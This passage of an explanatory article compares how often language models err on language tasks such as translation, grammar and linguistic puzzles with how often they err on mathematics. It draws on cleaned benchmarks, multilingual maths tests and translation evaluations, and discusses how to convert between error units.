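Asking the following questions would have exposed the problems with both translation figures. The table also gives the answers for Pardos and Bhandari's overall rate of 32%, which is old but well documented. If an article doesn't give the answers to the first three, its rate can't be compared with any other.

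| Question | 0.7% (Analytics Insight) | 10–18% (Teodoroiu) | 32% (Pardos and Bhandari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model have to do? | Summarise short articles | Translate specialist text | Solve algebra and statistics problems |
| What counted as a failure, and out of what? | A summary with unsupported content, out of all summaries | Not defined | A solution with a wrong answer or step, out of all solutions |
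| Which version of the model, and when? | Gemini 2.0 Flash, by April 2025 | Not stated | ChatGPT 3.5, December 2022 |
| How did the testers choose the items? | Short documents that every model summarised | Not stated | Textbook problems without pictures |
| Could the model have seen the items in training? | Possibly | Not stated | Possibly, since the textbooks are free online |
| How many attempts did it get? | One summary per document | Not stated | One reply per problem |
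| Who or what graded the output? | A detection program | Not stated | Six undergraduates |
| How large is the margin from chance? | About 0.6 points | Impossible to calculate | About 11 points |

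## Do the same models err more on language or on mathematics?

The answer depends on which language and mathematics tasks a test includes, and on what counts as an error. Figures from separate studies can't settle the question, because a gap between two rates may come from differences in the models, graders or settings. A few projects have tested the same models on both kinds of task under one procedure, but even their results disagree on which kind produces more errors.

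### Simple questions with the faults removed

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took questions from fifteen older benchmarks that most researchers considered solved. Six cover mathematics, three logic and three reading comprehension. The other three cover tables, pronouns and images. The team inspected the questions that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed flawed questions. This produced the *platinum* versions mentioned earlier, on which a perfect score should be possible.

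The paper's text gives the share of faulty questions in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, as 5%, but the counts in its table (27 of the 300 questions sampled) give 9%. One faulty question starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The reading tests were much worse, and the team removed between 16% and 34% of their questions. One removed question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which someone had made by changing a word in an older question.

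Because the faults were so uneven, the original tests exaggerated the models' trouble with language. Cleaning reduced the average error rate from 22% to 6% on the reading test with the most faults, and from 3.4% to 1.9% on GSM8K. The reading test's error rate was almost seven times GSM8K's before cleaning and about three times afterwards.

The table gives error rates for five of the 24 models and settings on the cleaned tests, calculated from the published counts.

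| Model | GSM8K | High-school mathematics | Reading (average of three tests) | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.1% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.5% | 8.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 16.4% | 3.1% | 7.2% |

The first two models reason at length before they answer, and they made more mistakes with pronouns than with high-school mathematics. The same was true of the other five entries for reasoning models. Of the 17 remaining entries, ten showed more mistakes in high-school mathematics and seven showed more with pronouns.

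In one pronoun question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" meant the pen instead of the coffee. Several models can fail on the same few questions, so the agreement among the reasoning models is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The error counts are also small. The rates for o1 come from five mistakes in 195 pronoun questions and one in 268 mathematics questions.

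Guessing is also more likely to succeed on the pronoun questions, which have two answer options, than on the mathematics questions, which have four. If all of GPT-4o's mistakes were unlucky guesses, its error rates of 5.1% on pronouns and 8.2% on mathematics would mean that it guessed on about 10% of the pronoun questions and 11% of the mathematics questions.

Some mistakes are hard to assign to either language or mathematics. Vendrow and colleagues asked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The model divided the 4,422 students by 6 and got 737, then rounded up to 738, explaining that a school can't hire a fraction of a bus. The test records this as a mathematics error, although the arithmetic was right and the model's mistake was to apply a common-sense rule where it wasn't needed.

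These models date from January 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models have since become the norm, so the first two rows of the table are probably the better guide to current models, though the rates are out of date. The best models of late 2026 still made some mistakes on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, but most errors on that test were visual, so it doesn't show whether these models err more on language or on mathematics.

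### Typos, plots and linguistic puzzles

LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly gets new questions, scores each model on both language and mathematics. Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led an edition revised over the winter holidays, with 94.5 in mathematics, 80.1 in reasoning, 79.7 in coding and 63.3 in agentic coding. Those four scores average 79.4, but the model's overall score was 76.2. If every category counts equally, the remaining categories, which include language, average less than 76, though the language score could be well above or below that average.

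A model could get a low language score on LiveBench and still write grammatically. The language tasks include correcting typos, sorting words into groups with a hidden connection, and putting the shuffled events of a plot in order. Typos are usually slips of the keyboard, such as "teh" for "the", and correcting them takes little knowledge of syntax. Someone who writes flawless English can also be bad at word puzzles.

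Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, tested 20 models on several language tasks, but not on mathematics. The hardest task was a set of puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. One puzzle gives phrases in Hadza, a language of Tanzania, with English translations such as "the giraffe's neck". The solver has to work out the grammar from these examples and translate "the male impalas' horns" into Hadza.

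Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the language puzzles, but averaged only 36.3 points out of 100. It also ranked first in translation, with an average rank of 1.02 across the language pairs. That rank means it beat the other models on almost every pair, but it does not measure how many mistakes Gemini made. A model can lead in translation and still lose nearly two-thirds of the points on another language task, so language has no single error rate to compare with one for mathematics.

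Linguistic puzzles also resemble mathematics, because the solver infers rules from a few examples and applies them exactly, with little help from memorised facts. Counting these puzzles as language would make models look much worse at language than counting only the sentence judgements and corrections covered earlier.

### The same mathematics in many languages

A mathematics error rate can also include errors caused by the language of the question. *PolyMath* (2025) measures this by asking the same 500 problems in 18 languages, at four levels from school arithmetic to olympiads and beyond. Since the mathematics stays the same, a difference in scores between two languages must come from the language, the translation or chance.

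*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 18 less well-served languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked the machine translations. They revised fewer than ten problems in Hindi but all 500 in Kazakh and Uzbek. The team also found translation errors in the original *PolyMath* and some wrong answers in its English version.

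They then tested 27 models. Scores averaged 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in four widely used ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish, but 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash. GPT-5.4 was among the most stable models, scoring about 16% in both groups of languages.

That 16% implies an error rate of 84% for a model that earned 95% of the marks on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scoring formula explains part of the contrast. It gives the four levels weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the score is

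(a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15,

where a₁ is accuracy at the easiest level and a₄ at the hardest. A model that solves every problem at the two easier levels and none at the two harder ones has half of the answers right but scores 20%. Conditions were also restrictive. Each model got one attempt per problem and at most 2,000 tokens for its reply, and many replies ended before the model had finished reasoning.

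Low scores also limit the measurable gap between languages. A model that scores 3% in English can't lose more than 3 points in Amharic, however badly it reads Amharic. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) similarly left out *PolyMath*'s hardest level because accuracy was too low in every language to show a meaningful difference. The average of 2.15 points may therefore understate how much accuracy a model loses in an unfamiliar language when its English score is higher.

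Hämmerl and colleagues tried to reduce the gap either by telling the models to reason in English or by machine-translating each problem back into a widely used language. Neither method helped most models much. If the models' only difficulty had been understanding the question, the second method should have worked, unless the translation introduced errors.

The team also had a subset of the models translate ordinary text, which allows a rare direct comparison of language and mathematics. Translation quality and mathematical accuracy had a correlation of 0.45, so differences in translation quality account for about a fifth of the variation in mathematical accuracy (0.45² ≈ 0.2). The two skills may not affect each other, since a model with more or better training is likely to do well at both.

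Models don't always score highest in English. The WMT25 task included the olympiad puzzles in 15 languages, and Claude 4 scored 24.6 points in English and 33.8 in German. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in Korean. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the models may have been so unsure of their answers that repeating the test in a single language would produce differences as large.

### Converting between units

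The next obstacle is that studies of translation, grammar and mathematics report different units. Translation studies often count errors per segment, which can be converted into the share of segments with at least one error. If errors fall independently and average λ per segment, that share is

1 − e^(−λ),

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to the WMT25 counts of major errors.

| Translations from English into | Major errors per segment | Segments with a major error, if errors are independent |
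|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.2 | 18% |
| Chinese | 0.4 | 33% |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 67% |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 82% |

The true shares of faulty segments are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. If the faulty Icelandic segments averaged four major errors each, about 43% of segments would be faulty.

The 18% for Japanese and GPT-5.5's 3% error rate on contest problems don't show that models are six times worse at translation. The WMT25 figure is an average over many systems, which did not include GPT-5.5. Even if both figures belonged to one model, the ratio would depend on the units. Suppose, for example, that a segment has 100 words in five sentences, a solution has 20 steps, and errors occur independently.

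| Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|
| A translated segment | 18% |
| A translated sentence | 4% |
| A translated word | 0.2% |
| A contest problem | 3% |
| A step in a solution | 0.15% |

Compared with the share of mathematics problems that the models get wrong, their translation error rate is much higher per segment, slightly higher per sentence, and far lower per word. None of these comparisons is obviously the right one, because a problem has one answer that the solver needs, while a translated page may be useful even with a bad sentence in it.

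Running every task in one contest doesn't remove this difficulty. In a contest organised by WMT (2026), each entry was a single model that had to translate, answer questions, correct spelling and grammar, and solve mathematics problems in Ukrainian or two Sorbian languages. All entries started from Qwen3.5 2B, which has two billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from the two easier levels of *PolyMath*, and the final ranking gave all five kinds of task equal weight.

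The scores still have different meanings. The organisers score mathematics by accuracy, the share of right answers, and translation by chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words the output shares with a reference translation. A good translation that uses different words can therefore score far below 100. The average of the five scores can rank the entries, because all entries are scored the same way, but a model that scores 60 in both translation and mathematics isn't necessarily equally good at both.

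The grammar task in this contest is closer to the all-or-nothing scoring of mathematics. Each sentence contains at most one mistake, and the model must find the wrong word and supply the right form. This avoids the problem that a learner's sentence often has several valid corrections, but it excludes errors that need a change in word order or a rewritten clause.

The lowest achievable error rate also differs between language and mathematics. A perfect solver can get 0% wrong on a mathematics test with a sound answer key. Two good editors will correct the same essay differently, so either one would show some errors if scored against the other's edits. Annotators also find errors in human translations. An error rate of 20% could therefore be close to the best possible in grammar correction but poor in school arithmetic.

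### Comparing models with people

One remedy is to compare the model with people on the same task. The table gives this comparison for two language tasks, one mathematics contest and the linguistic puzzles. The figures for AIME, sentence pairs and translation come from studies described earlier.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5: 5% of answers wrong | Top 1% of participants: 16% wrong |
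| Choosing the better of two English sentences | Three models from 2026: 5% to 6% disagreement with the majority | One judge: 13% disagreement with the other judges' majority |
| Translation at WMT26 | PseudoRef: 78.0 out of 100 | Human translations of the same segments: 83.7 out of 100 |
| Linguistics olympiad puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.3 out of 100 | The 2024 winner: 79 out of 100 |

The models did better than people in one language task and in the mathematics contest, and worse in translation and the puzzles. Whether a task involves language or mathematics therefore doesn't predict whether models or people will do better. Comparing models with people is more informative than comparing raw error rates, because it accounts for the difficulty of each task and for disagreement among competent people.

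The comparison's main weakness is the choice of people. An ordinary judge is much easier to match than the winner of an international olympiad. Kocmi and colleagues note that Gemini's score would barely have earned a bronze medal, so it looks comparable to the lowest-scoring medallists' scores but weak beside the winner's. The conditions can also differ. Human judges marked the winner's answers, while software scored Gemini's and probably overestimated the quality of its translations.

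### Weighing errors by cost

A second remedy is to multiply each error rate by the harm an error does. Suppose a model gets 3% of calculations wrong and makes a grammar mistake in 20% of letters. If a wrong calculation costs £100 and a grammar mistake costs £1, the expected cost is £3 per calculation and 20p per letter. The expected cost per letter would be higher than the cost per calculation only if each grammar mistake cost more than £15.

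MQM already weighs errors in this way within translation, but its weights don't carry over to mathematics, because they don't represent money or any other quantity that both fields share. The harm an error does also varies from user to user. A grammar mistake matters little in a private note but may matter a lot in a contract, where a misplaced clause can change who owes what.

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. A user can often check the solution to an equation by substituting it back, and a program can check a proof written in Lean. Someone who needs a translation because they can't read the source has no such check. A fluent mistranslation may therefore do more harm than a wrong answer in mathematics, even if it is less common.

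### Errors per hour of work

A third remedy is to count errors per hour of the human work that the model replaces. Contestants get three hours for the 15 problems on an AIME paper, so GPT-5.5's rate of about one mistake in 30 problems is about one mistake in six hours of work. A translator who handles 300 words an hour would translate 1,800 words in that time, or 18 segments of 100 words. At 0.2 major errors per segment, the English-to-Japanese systems at WMT25 would make three or four major errors in that much text.

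Measured by errors per hour of human work, translation looks about three or four times as error-prone as contest mathematics. But this measure makes models look more reliable on long problems. If a typical FrontierMath problem in Tiers 1 to 3 takes a researcher four hours, Claude Fable 5's 13% error rate means one mistake in about 31 hours of work. It would seem about five times as reliable on these problems as GPT-5.5 is on AIME, although it fails on a share of problems four times as large.

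The hourly count also treats all failures as equally easy to repair. A bilingual editor can fix a mistranslated phrase in a minute and keep the rest of the page, but a wrong answer to a FrontierMath problem may leave the researcher with all four hours of work still to do. The time a qualified person needs to find and correct the errors would be a better common unit.
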